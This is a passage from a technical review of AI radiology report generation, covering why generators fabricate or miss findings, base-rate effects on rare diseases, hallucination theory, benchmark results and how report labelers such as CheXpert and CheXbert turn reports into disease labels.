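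The language prior does not explain all of this. The classifier in the last row has no text decoder and still kept 40% of its answers, because it often misreads films. Much of what looks like ignoring the image is therefore weak image recognition. The difference between 40% and about 50% is a better guide to how much the language model adds to the problem, but it is still rough because the systems have different image encoders.

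High scores can hide unsupported findings. A version of MedGemma that received only the question text correctly answered 91.8% of 452 questions in which the finding was always present. It scored higher on them than all the multimodal models that used the image, because it nearly always answered "yes".

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in the leading commercial models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When asked about images that were not attached, the models confidently described details of them more than 60% of the time on average. Across six benchmarks, four of the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy with no images. A small text-only model trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark outperformed radiologists on the benchmark's held-out questions.

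These studies used questions and short descriptions, so they don't measure the error rate of reports. Without a usable image, different models default to different answers. Asked repeatedly to diagnose images that did not exist, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis. In the test by Lotfinia and colleagues, the multimodal models that used the image received random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the film. They either declined to answer or answered "no" to every question about a finding. A prior can therefore lead one system to fabricate findings and another to deny findings that are present.

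Generators also write unsupported findings because they rely on the text they have already written. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and Subramanian in which models received the start of a report along with either a real or a blank image. The more report text the models received, the less difference the real image made. This fits how decoders are trained, because the preceding words in training come from a radiologist and are a good guide to what follows. When the decoder generates a report, the preceding words are its own, so an early mistake makes later ones more likely. To address this, Yang and colleagues generate the text for each group of anatomical regions separately.

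### Reports that describe earlier films

Radiologists' reports compare the current film with earlier ones, using words such as "unchanged" and "worsening". A generator that receives only the current film has no evidence for these comparisons, but training still penalizes it for failing to predict the words. It therefore learns how often they occur and in which phrases, and writes them at about the same rate for new patients.

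Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar drew attention to this problem in 2022. According to *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Ramesh and colleagues found references to earlier examinations in more than 76% of MIMIC-CXR training reports. They filtered out or rewrote those references and retrained the generator on the cleaned reports. This reduced the invented comparisons, but a generator trained that way can no longer describe real change when an earlier film is available.

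*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* measured the problem again in 2025 by training MedGemma-4B, a medical multimodal model, on single images and counting the generated texts that contained any of 33 cue words or phrases, such as "new", "stable" and "from prior". Although the model had no earlier film, 22.9% of the findings sections and 43.8% of the impressions contained at least one cue. The count is approximate, since it would include phrases like "recent surgery" that don't refer to an earlier film.

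The team also trained a version that received the patient's earlier films and reports whenever they existed. When they tested this version without them, the rates fell to 10.7% and 25.8%. This is good evidence for the cause, because a model trained with earlier films could learn that words like "unchanged" go with an earlier film, instead of treating them as ordinary vocabulary. A quarter of its impressions still contained a cue, so it did not learn this completely.

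Li and colleagues tried to stop a model from referring to earlier films without retraining it. They used pairs of reports with the same content, only one of which referred to earlier films. They calculated a direction that corresponds to the comparative style from the differences between the model's internal activations on the two versions. They then shifted the activations away from that direction while the model was writing.

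Suppressing references to earlier examinations in MIMIC-CXR impressions written by BiomedGPT lowered the average score from a classifier that detects such references from 0.237 to 0.189. Macro F1 for diseases rose from 0.224 to 0.321. If the comparisons had reflected something in the image, suppressing them should have made the diagnoses worse. The improvement suggests that the comparative style is largely separate from the diagnostic content and may even interfere with it. However, the classifier score fell by only a fifth, and the method worked less well on LLaVA-Med, where the image enters as a block at the start of the text.

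### Clinical notes in the prompt

When a generator receives clinical notes along with the film, a note such as "rule out heart failure" can make the generator more likely to report signs of heart failure, whatever the film shows.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues tested the effect of such notes on LLaVA-Med. They had it write reports for MIMIC-CXR films, first with no notes and then with one section of the radiologist's original report added to the prompt. The added section was the indication (the reason for the examination), the technique, the comparison or the history. The table gives the F1 score for five common findings, in percent, and their simple average in the last column.

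| Added text | Atelectasis | Cardiomegaly | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 11.6 | 54.2 | 23.8 |
| Indication | 37.5 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 15.1 | 48.4 | 23.6 |
| Technique | 39.4 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 53.2 | 20.7 |
| Comparison | 31.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 41.8 | 16.6 |
| History | 38.1 | 12.6 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 52.3 | 23.3 |
| All four | 22.2 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 21.1 |

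Adding the indication barely changed the average score but changed the scores for individual diseases considerably. Scores rose for cardiomegaly and edema and fell for atelectasis and pleural effusion. Zhang, Meng and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart often accompanies other conditions in the patient's notes, so the text helps the model guess it, while atelectasis and effusion require a close look at the image.

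That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it, because an F1 score does not show whether the model reported the disease mentioned in the indication. A more direct test would pair each film with another patient's indication and count how often the disease suspected in that indication appeared in the draft.

The technique row shows the problem most clearly. Adding that section cut the F1 for edema from 11.6 to 0.9, although it describes how the staff took the film and normally has no bearing on whether the patient has edema. The comparison section lowered performance the most overall, probably because it mentions earlier films that the model did not have. LLaVA-Med is also a weak model to test. The version in the film-swapping study gave the same answer whatever the image showed, and a model that makes little use of the image has little evidence to set against a misleading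 note.

Models handle clinical notes better when they are trained with them. Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, trained the same generator with different combinations of patient data, ten times for each combination. Adding the indication raised the CheXbert F1 from 30.1 to 32.8, and adding the history raised it to 31.7. In the 2025 study of structured reports, giving MedGemma-4B clinical context only in training or only at test time raised its F1 in the findings task by less than one point on the main test set. Giving it context at both stages raised the score by more than three points.

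A higher F1 does not show that the extra correct findings came from the film. Nicolson and colleagues also improved their scores, raising F1 to 32.1, by adding the patient's list of regular medicines. They explain that the list may include furosemide, a drug that doctors prescribe for excess fluid, which often goes with edema. Because this link is real, a generator that has learned it will be right about edema more often.

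But such a finding is less useful than it seems to the doctor reading the report. The doctor already knows about the drug and the suspected heart failure, and ordered the film to get independent evidence. If the draft reports edema mainly because of the notes, it repeats the doctor's suspicion as though the film had confirmed it. The notes can also influence radiologists, but a radiologist has at least looked for the edema.

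### How much of the error is unavoidable

A separate line of theory holds that any language model will make some false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. The argument applies to any network architecture, even if the training text contains no errors.

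The argument turns a generator into a classifier. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses to a prompt and $E$ the set of erroneous ones. The generator gives each response $x$ a probability $q(x)$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to $E$. Suppose half the items in a test are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors drawn uniformly from $E$. The generator can then classify the items by accepting any with $q(x) > 1/|E|$ as valid.

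This classifier can go wrong in two ways:

- It accepts an erroneous response. The generator must then give that response a probability above $1/|E|$, so it produces such errors at least as often as the test contains them among its false items.
- It rejects a valid response, which means that the generator gives it too little probability. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the missing probability has gone elsewhere, and if there are few valid responses, most of it has gone to errors.

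Adding the two cases together gives the bound:

$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half the test. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the generator's total probability for the accepted items is from their true share. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary next-word training tends to keep it small.

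A birthday shows the bound at its strongest. Suppose a model must name a person's birthday and the training data give no clue. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The best the model can do is give each date a probability of $1/365$, just under the threshold of $1/364$. The classifier therefore rejects every answer, including the correct ones, which make up half the test. Under the bound, at least $1 - 1/364$ of the model's answers, or 99.7%, will be wrong. Random guessing is also wrong 99.7% of the time.

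A pneumothorax is different because there is one right statement and one wrong one, so $|V|/|E|$ equals 1. The classification error of a useful classifier is at most one half, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality is uninformative.

Treating the whole report as one response gives a weak bound. With 14 yes-or-no findings, there are 16,383 wrong combinations for each right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. But a wrong combination drawn at random has about seven findings wrong, and almost any classifier could spot it. The classification error is therefore close to zero, and so is the bound, even if the generator misses every small pneumothorax.

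The earlier version of the theory has a similar limit. According to the follow-up paper *Innovation* (2026), *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that, under certain assumptions, a model whose probabilities match how often things are true must produce falsehoods at a rate roughly equal to the "missing mass", the probability of facts that never appeared in training. *Innovation* also notes that the bound becomes trivial once the training set is large compared with the number of unseen statements. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" both appear thousands of times in training reports, so neither adds to the missing mass.

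The basic link between writing and classifying does carry over to radiology. A decoder that must either assert or deny a pneumothorax is classifying, whatever words it uses, so it can't be right more often than the best possible reading of its input allows. If a pneumothorax is too small to show on the film, no change to the training, not even a clean set of reports, will let the generator detect it from the film.

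The birthday argument does apply to facts that the image does not contain. If the generator has only the current film, the size of last week's effusion is much like a stranger's birthday, since there are many possible answers and little evidence for any of them. A generator that mentions it will often be wrong. The remedy is to supply the earlier film or stop the generator from making the comparison. If the image is blank, the argument applies to every finding.

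The theory doesn't make the rest of the errors unavoidable. The classifier trained by Jin and colleagues used the same kind of films as the generators it outperformed, and the probes in the CT study used the generator's own activations. Both did better than the reports, so the reports' error rates were well above any minimum that the images imposed.

A generator can also avoid the forced choice by writing that it cannot exclude a pneumothorax. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models rarely express uncertainty because most benchmarks give no credit for it, so guessing earns a higher score. Radiology scores can have the same effect. Li and colleagues, for example, counted uncertain labels as negative when they computed disease F1, so a report that said a real pneumothorax could not be excluded scored the same as one that denied it.

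## Why rare findings are missed, and doubtful when reported

Because few patients have a rare finding, the decoder needs stronger evidence before it will report it. The low prevalence also gives a doctor less reason to believe the finding when the decoder does report it.

### How few examples there are

Jin and colleagues counted the positive labels for each CheXpert category in the MIMIC-CXR test set, which has 3,858 samples.

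| Category | Positive samples | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Lung Opacity | 1,392 | 36% |
| Support Devices | 1,345 | 35% |
| Cardiomegaly | 1,271 | 33% |
| Pleural Effusion | 1,056 | 27% |
| Atelectasis | 841 | 22% |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 730 | 19% |
| Edema | 563 | 15% |
| Lung Lesion | 199 | 5% |
| Consolidation | 176 | 5% |
| Pneumonia | 165 | 4% |
| Fracture | 148 | 4% |
| Pleural Other | 122 | 3% |
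| Pneumothorax | 75 | 2% |

The top seven categories account for 89% of these positive labels, and the other six share the remaining 11%.

Smaller collections contain very few positive cases of some findings. The usual test split of IU X-Ray has 590 samples, with two positives each for pneumothorax, pneumonia and consolidation, so a generator's recall on any of them can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Jin and colleagues tested on nearly the whole collection instead, which raised the number of pneumothorax images to 22. They counted the two views of each patient separately, so those images probably come from about 11 studies.

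Even test sets that researchers build for rare conditions contain few positive cases. *CARE-X* (2026), which presents a radiology model with its own disease classifier, uses 1,047 films to test for five urgent conditions in hospital patients. Each condition appears in about 27 to 54 films (2.6% to 5.2%).

These counts leave out most of the long tail, the many findings that each appear in few reports, because the 14 CheXpert categories mostly cover common findings. There is no category for goiter (an enlarged thyroid gland) or pneumoperitoneum (free gas in the abdomen, which can be a sign of a perforated bowel). *Ran Score* (2026), which proposes a replacement metric, warns that scores based on CheXbert labels may overlook such findings.

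Other label schemas cover more findings. CXR-LT, a series of public competitions in classifying chest X-rays, used 45 categories in 2024, including 19 newly added rare findings, according to *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

Generators seldom name diseases outside the 14 categories. *CheXPoT* (2026), which describes a program for correcting drafts, searched 4,145 reports by MedGemma for such diseases and found 48 mentions of chronic lung disease and 8 of scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. The paper concludes that the 14 labels capture virtually everything useful in the reports. That may be true of MedGemma's reports, but the search covered only the text, so it could not show how many cases MedGemma had missed on the films.

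### Why the likeliest statement denies a rare finding

Suppose a film shows a faint line that is 50 times as common in patients with a certain finding as in patients without it. The line is strong evidence for the finding, but how confident a decoder should be also depends on how common the finding is.

The calculation uses odds, the chance that the finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. If a share $p$ of patients have the finding, then:

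$$\text{odds after seeing the line} = 50 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When a line in the report multiplies the odds of a finding by 50, the resulting probability depends on how common the finding is. If 20% of patients have it, the odds rise from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 12.5, a probability of 93%. If 0.5% have it, the odds rise from about 0.005 to 0.25, a probability of 20%.

Given equally strong evidence for a common finding and a rare one, a decoder that has learned these probabilities and writes the likelier statement will report the common finding and deny the rare one. Based on the MIMIC-CXR counts, the evidence in the film must multiply the odds that a finding is present by about 1.8 for lung opacity, 2.7 for pleural effusion, 25 for fracture and 50 for pneumothorax before "present" becomes the likelier answer.

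If all errors count the same, a generator makes fewer of them by denying the rarer finding, even when the line is visible. Suppose 50 of 10,000 patients have the finding, and the line shows up in half of those 50 and in 1% of everyone else. The line then appears on 25 films with the finding and about 100 without it. On these films, a generator that always reported the finding would be right 25 times and wrong about 100 times, while one that always denied it would be wrong only 25 times.

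A missed finding and a false alarm don't matter equally to a doctor, who may think it worth rechecking 100 films to catch 25 pneumothoraxes. Word-by-word training ignores this difference.

Having the decoder sample its words in proportion to their probabilities does not help much. It would report the finding on about 25 of the 125 films with the line, but only about five of those patients would have it. It would still miss most of the real cases and add about 20 fabricated ones.

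*Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of choosing words in real radiology models. When the models always took the most likely word, they repeated safe, generic text and dropped clinical terms, yet still scored well on word overlap. Random choice produced more varied reports but risked new bias in how the models linked medical terms to demographic groups.

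### Why a reported rare finding is often false

The table compares two invented findings, one rare and one common. In this example, 2% of patients have the rare finding, and the generator reports it for 30% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. The common finding affects 30% of patients, and the generator reports it for 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't.

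| In 10,000 films | Rare finding | Common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have it | 200 | 3,000 |
| Correctly reported | 60 | 2,400 |
| Missed | 140 | 600 |
| Falsely reported | 98 | 700 |
| Share of real cases missed | 70% | 20% |
| Share of reported cases that are false | 62% | 23% |

Of the 158 patients reported to have the rare finding, 98 do not have it. This happens because most patients don't have the finding, and 1% of those 9,800 patients is more than 30% of the 200 who do. If 30% of patients had the finding, and the generator's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, only 7% of its reports of the finding would be false.

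This explains why some researchers conclude that generators hallucinate rare findings and others that they miss them. The same generator can give both results on the same films, depending on how errors are counted. Of the cases it reports, 62% are false for the rare finding and 23% for the common one. Of the real cases, it misses 70% for the rare finding and 20% for the common one. Researchers who count fabrications per film will instead conclude that the common finding is the bigger problem, because it produces seven times as many.

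False reports are hard to fix by making the generator slightly more cautious. For nine out of ten reports of the rare finding to be true, with 30% of cases still found, the generator could make only about seven false reports in 9,800 films, a false-alarm rate of 0.07%.

Changing how readily a system reports findings mostly trades missed findings for false ones, or the reverse. *Graph-Augmented Topological Internalization with Dual-Stream Classifiers for Medical Report Generation* (Tang, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator whose decoder receives predicted disease labels. Adjusting the cut-offs for calling a disease positive raised recall from 0.472 to 0.592 but lowered precision from 0.606 to 0.492, so F1 rose only from 0.531 to 0.537.

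### What six general models did with 856 films

HalluCXR (Wang and Li, May 2026) also counted fabricated and missed findings for each disease, using 856 frontal films from 220 patients in MIMIC-CXR. According to labels from the radiologists' reports, 153 films were normal, 212 had one finding, 241 had two or three, and 250 had at least four.

The six models produced 15,408 outputs in response to three prompts about each film. The prompts were for a description of everything visible, which is the closest to writing a report, a judgment on whether a particular finding was present, and a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain the film. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL write free text, while BiomedCLIP only picks findings from a fixed list by comparing the film with each name.

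A keyword program that recognizes negation compared every output with the labels. Its results closely matched those of two of the researchers, who checked 250 outputs by hand (F1 of 0.959).

The models most often fabricated common findings: lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and cardiomegaly (24.1%). They most often missed uncommon ones: enlarged cardiomediastinum (79.8%), fracture (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). This matches the arithmetic for errors per film and per real case. The rates do not show what share of reported pneumothoraxes were false, so they cannot confirm that rare findings are doubtful when reported.

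Wang and Li attribute the pattern to frequencies that the models learned in training. That is plausible, but the prompts could also have caused some of it. A doctor who asks for a differential diagnosis wants to know what might be making the patient ill, so a good answer could leave out an old rib fracture. Some models also favored one answer on the yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-NeXT did no better than chance because it usually answered yes, while Qwen2-VL usually answered no and confirmed only about 21% of the findings that were present.

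Overall, the models made errors far more often when asked to describe the film (79% to 97% of answers, depending on the model) than when asked yes-or-no questions (21% to 65%).

HalluCXR also reports that about 52% of the errors on normal films fell into the most dangerous of three grades, compared with 27% to 44% on other films. The grading scale explains part of this difference. A normal film has no findings to miss, so nearly every error on it is an invented finding, and the scale's example of a dangerous error is a pneumothorax invented on a normal film.

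The result is weaker if we count the outputs with at least one severe error. By that measure, only Gemini 3 Flash did worst on normal films, at 67%, while the other five models did worst on films with disease. Even so, the keyword program found errors in 89% of Gemini's answers about normal films and 54% of GPT-5.1's, so both models reported disease in many healthy patients.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its answers, and about three-quarters of those contained an error. Length was a better predictor, because outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. Much of that gap comes from the prompts, since yes-or-no answers are short and easier to get right. Among open-ended descriptions alone, length only modestly separated outputs with errors from those without (AUROC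 0.645).

The HalluCXR percentages are weak evidence of how often report generators make errors, because none of the five models that write text was built for radiology, the prompts were generic, and newer models have since replaced the commercial ones. The rates for rare findings also come from very few patients. Only 18 films had a fracture and 21 had a pneumothorax. Wang and Li warn that mistakes in the fracture labels may have inflated the share of missed fractures.

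### Generators built for CT

Models built for radiology show the same weakness, sometimes more strongly. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four generators on chest CT scans from CT-RATE. They ranked 18 findings by frequency and compared recall for the rarest quarter with recall for the most common quarter. The last column gives the share of 1,564 scans that received each generator's most repeated report.

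| Generator | Recall, rarest quarter | Recall, commonest quarter | Most repeated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.035 | 0.207 | 28.9% |
| HULU-Med | 0.058 | 0.300 | 0.7% |
| Reg2Rg | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.3% |
| SAMF | 0.000 | 0.187 | 20.8% |

CT-CHAT gave 452 scans the same normal report. SAMF wrote only about 19 different reports for all 1,564 scans. The radiologists' most repeated report appeared 13 times.

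The "rare" findings here are the six least common, and each still appeared in 7% to 11% of scans. Pericardial effusion, fluid around the heart, was present in 112 scans. SAMF and Reg2Rg reported it in none of them, and CT-CHAT reported it in one. CT-CHAT's stock normal report states that there is no pericardial effusion, which was false for any patient with the condition who received that report.

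Models that vary their reports can also miss rare findings. HULU-Med and Reg2Rg almost never repeated a report, yet they missed more than 90% of the rarest findings. Checking only that reports varied from patient to patient would not have revealed this failure.

Like the CT generator that Liang and colleagues probed, a generator of CT-CHAT's type loses information between the image encoder and the report. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tried three image encoders of increasing quality. A simple classifier on top of each encoder reached a macro F1 of 0.385, 0.464 and 0.512. A generator trained on the same encoders scored 0.189, 0.184 and 0.193, so better encoders did not meaningfully improve its score.

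The team then had a classifier detect the findings and a separate language model write them up, using similar past reports as a guide. Recall on the rarest quarter of findings rose to 0.628, about the same as on the most common quarter (0.622). But the reports also included many doubtful findings, listing an average of 5.3 per scan when 3.4 were present. Precision, averaged over the 18 findings, was about 0.4, compared with 0.49 for CT-CHAT, which reported few findings.

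Progress since then has been limited. *RadSight* (2026) reports that earlier systems such as CT-CHAT detect less than 16% of the findings on CT-RATE. RadSight detects 32%, so it still misses about two out of three, and its precision is 45%.

### What frequency does not explain

How common a disease is does not fully determine how well a generator reports it. Jin and colleagues plotted an ordinary generator's F1 for each of the 14 categories, in order of the number of training examples, and the scores did not rise steadily. In the test by Zhang, Meng and colleagues, LLaVA-Med did far better on pleural effusion than on cardiomegaly, although the MIMIC-CXR test set has more films with cardiomegaly.

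A finding's frequency still matters in its own right. *SURE-Med* (Gu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator with and without extra weight on sentences about rarer diseases. With the extra weight, F1 more than doubled for consolidation and for "pleural other", while it barely changed or fell slightly for common findings. The films were the same both times, so for at least those two categories, the generator had done badly partly because training gave them too little weight, and not only because they are hard to see.

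Some rare findings are hard for both radiologists and AI models to detect. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared five report generators with radiologists on chest films of emergency patients who had fever or breathing problems. The generators and the radiologists both did poorly on aortic aneurysm, pneumoperitoneum, and abnormalities in the center of the chest. A frontal film flattens the whole chest into one image, so the heart can hide a swollen aorta, and more training examples would not make it visible.

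Competitors in the 2026 CXR-LT competition built classifiers that produce no text, so the results measure how well models recognize findings, separately from how well they write reports. Dong and colleagues gave them 142,928 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels taken from the reports. The test used 1,400 other X-rays with labels that radiologists had reviewed.

The main score was average precision. For each finding, the organizers ranked all the films by the classifier's score and averaged the precision at each film that had the finding. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of films with the finding.

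| Frequency of finding | Winning team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 |

Most of the drop in scores is between common and medium-frequency findings, and the third-placed team scored slightly higher on rare findings than on medium ones, so the decline with rarity is less steady than Dong and colleagues describe. A random ranking scores much lower on rare findings than on common ones, so 0.468 on findings in fewer than 1% of films is a better result, relative to chance, than 0.734 on common findings.

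The winner's average score of 0.826 on the very rare findings depends mostly on a few films. It covers six findings: emphysema, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together in the space around the lung), pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin), pneumoperitoneum and azygos lobe. For hydropneumothorax, the winner scored 1.000 and the other five teams between 0.003 and 0.167. With a single positive film, average precision is one divided by that film's rank, so a film ranked sixth gives 0.167. The scores therefore look like those of a single film that the winner ranked first and another team ranked sixth, and a different film could have reversed the order.

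Some findings are easy to detect even when they are very rare. An azygos lobe is a harmless variant in which a vein cuts a fine curved line through the top of the right lung. It is one of the six very rare findings, yet the top three teams scored between 0.892 and 0.958 on it. The winner scored only 0.479 on lung nodules, which are far more common, because a nodule is a small spot that a rib or blood vessel can hide or resemble. Rarity can still lower scores on an easy finding, since two other teams scored below 0.02 on the azygos lobe.

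A category can also score badly because its boundary is vague. Enlarged cardiomediastinum, the finding that models missed most often in HalluCXR, has no clear cutoff for how wide the outline must be. HalluCXR's labels mark it positive in 30 films and uncertain in 40. It counts as rare there, at 3.5% of the films, but it is positive in 19% of the test set that Jin and colleagues used. The two sets contain different films, but no other category differs nearly as much, so the two labeling programs probably classify the same kind of sentence differently. If so, some of the "missed" cases are disagreements about what counts as enlarged.

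Detection also depends on whether a disease tends to occur with others. Tang and colleagues built disease co-occurrence rates into their classifier. On films with at least two abnormalities, this raised the scores for pneumothorax, pleural effusion and "pleural other" but lowered the score for fracture. Pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, often accompanies heart disease, so an enlarged heart is a useful hint. A broken rib usually follows an injury, and there are few hints of it elsewhere on the film.

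### Findings with no labeled examples

The other CXR-LT task in 2026 covered six findings for which the competitors had no training labels. The winning team used a model pretrained to match chest X-rays with text from MIMIC-CXR, and ranked the test X-rays by how well each matched a written description of the finding. Some of these diseases probably appeared in that text, so they were unlabeled rather than absent from the model's training data.

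The test used 384 films, each with at least one of the six findings. The last column is the share of films with the finding, which is roughly what a random ranking would score.

| Finding | Winning team | Share of films |
|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 0.878 | 71% |
| Bulla (a large air pocket in the lung) | 0.640 | 9% |
| Goiter | 0.617 | 9% |
| Adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes) | 0.305 | 7% |
| Osteopenia (thin bones) | 0.127 | 4% |
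| Infarction (lung tissue that has lost its blood supply) | 0.023 | 1% |

Scoliosis has the highest score, but that score is the least informative because 71% of the films showed the condition. Bulla and goiter are the real successes. Both change the shape of a structure on the film in a way that can be described in a sentence. Thin bones look only slightly darker than normal ones, and image settings can also make bones look darker. Infarction appeared in only three films, so its score is almost useless as a measurement.

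Report generation is a harder version of this task because the competitors knew which six findings to look for, while a generator has to produce "goiter" without being given it as an option, from everything it could write about a chest.

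## Turning reports into disease labels

Developers can use a list of diseases to train a generator only if they know which training films show each disease. Few films have labels from a radiologist, but nearly every film has a report. Developers therefore use a labeler, a program that converts each report into a row of labels, with one column for each finding in the schema.

In the invented case, the radiologist wrote "Moderate left pleural effusion. Small right pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." Of the 14 CheXpert categories, pleural effusion and pneumothorax are positive, cardiomegaly is negative, and the rest are blank.

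### From rules to language models

The first widely used labelers ran on hand-written rules. The one that Irvin and colleagues built for CheXpert works in three stages:

1. It searches the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled, such as the different ways of saying that the heart is enlarged.
2. It classifies each mention as uncertain, negative or positive, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
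3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive. Otherwise an uncertain mention takes priority over a negative one, and a finding with no mention stays blank.

The labeler checks for some expressions of uncertainty before it checks for negation, because a negation rule for "exclude" would otherwise mark pneumothorax as absent in "cannot exclude pneumothorax".

NegBio, an earlier labeler from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also used grammatical rules but relied on general medical software to find the mentions. Irvin and colleagues compared it with the CheXpert labeler on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had labeled. For finding mentions of cardiomegaly, NegBio had an F1 of 0.647 and the CheXpert labeler 0.973. For recognizing that a report ruled out cardiomegaly, their F1 scores were 0 and 0.909. NegBio had supplied the labels for ChestX-ray14,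 a large public dataset. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* notes that later studies found those labels much less accurate than first reported.

Rules fail on wording their writers did not foresee. The CheXpert labeler marked a fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", and it did not recognize "cariomegaly" as a misspelling of "cardiomegaly".

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with BERT, a language model that can learn to classify text. They trained it on about 190,000 reports with labels from the CheXpert rules, then on the 1,000 reports with radiologists' labels. To add more varied wording to this small set, they translated the reports into German and back, which for example turned "rib fractures" into "broken ribs".

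They tested the resulting labeler on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports labeled by radiologists. Its average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a second radiologist. The table orders the findings by how often the rules marked them positive in the Stanford reports.

| Category | Positive in Stanford reports | CheXbert F1 | Gain over rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural Other | 1.3% | 0.534 | +0.056 |
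| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 0.835 | +0.151 |
| Lung Lesion | 3.7% | 0.664 | −0.019 |
| Fracture | 3.9% | 0.791 | +0.120 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 4.8% | 0.713 | +0.100 |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 0.877 | +0.105 |
| Pneumothorax | 9.3% | 0.928 | +0.046 |
| Cardiomegaly | 12.2% | 0.815 | +0.051 |
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 0.940 | +0.023 |
| Edema | 26.1% | 0.881 | +0.017 |
| Pleural Effusion | 40.4% | 0.919 | +0.014 |
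| Lung Opacity | 49.4% | 0.741 | −0.021 |
| Support Devices | 56.5% | 0.888 | +0.021 |

The five rarest findings have an average score of 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the other eight. Rarity is not the only cause of low scores, since lung opacity is very common and still scores poorly, probably because so many different phrases can describe it. The score for "pleural other" is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.67. If this finding is as rare in the test reports as at Stanford, only about nine of the 687 reports were positive for it.

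These scores combine F1 for positive, negative and uncertain labels, weighted by how often each occurs. In the Stanford reports, 70% of the statements about pneumothorax are negative. The 0.928 score for pneumothorax may therefore mostly reflect how well CheXbert recognizes "no pneumothorax", which is easier than recognizing an unusual description of a real one.

Large language models can label reports from written instructions, without thousands of training examples for each finding. *CLEAR* (2025) found that one such model beat both CheXbert and the CheXpert rules when tested against expert labels, and cites fracture and "pleural other" as findings the older labelers struggle with. *Ran Score* describes a language model with instructions that clinicians helped refine. Its macro-averaged score rose from 0.753 to 0.956, and it beat CheXbert by 15.7 percentage points on the labels they shared.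 The 0.956 comes from the project's development reports, so it is probably somewhat too high.

*Med-AR* (2026), which trains a classifier for rare findings, had seven language models label the same reports. It measured their agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement was high for the named groups of findings (0.79 to 0.98) but only 0.56 for the "other findings" group. Most of the remaining disagreement came from models giving the same abnormality different names.

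Agreement between labelers does not show that a label is correct. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) notes this about its own labels, because the second labeler was instructed to follow the first one's conventions.

A labeler's reliability can also change from one hospital to another. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compared the CheXpert rules with CheXbert on MIMIC-CXR and on X-rays from US veterans' hospitals. Their disagreement rate on cardiomegaly was 39.1% in MIMIC-CXR and 13.7% in the veterans' data.

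### What to do with "uncertain" and "unmentioned"

Developers must still decide how to handle findings labeled "uncertain" or "unmentioned." In *Quality Control for Radiology Report Generation Models via Auxiliary Auditing Components*, Warr, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) reduced the four states to two by counting "uncertain" as positive and "unmentioned" as negative, partly to offset the shortage of positive examples. In PromptMRG, Jin and colleagues kept all four states.

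| What the radiologist wrote | Two states | Four states |
|---|---|---|
| "Small right pneumothorax" | Positive | Positive |
| "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" | Positive | Uncertain |
| "No pneumothorax" | Negative | Negative |
| Nothing about pneumothorax | Negative | Blank |

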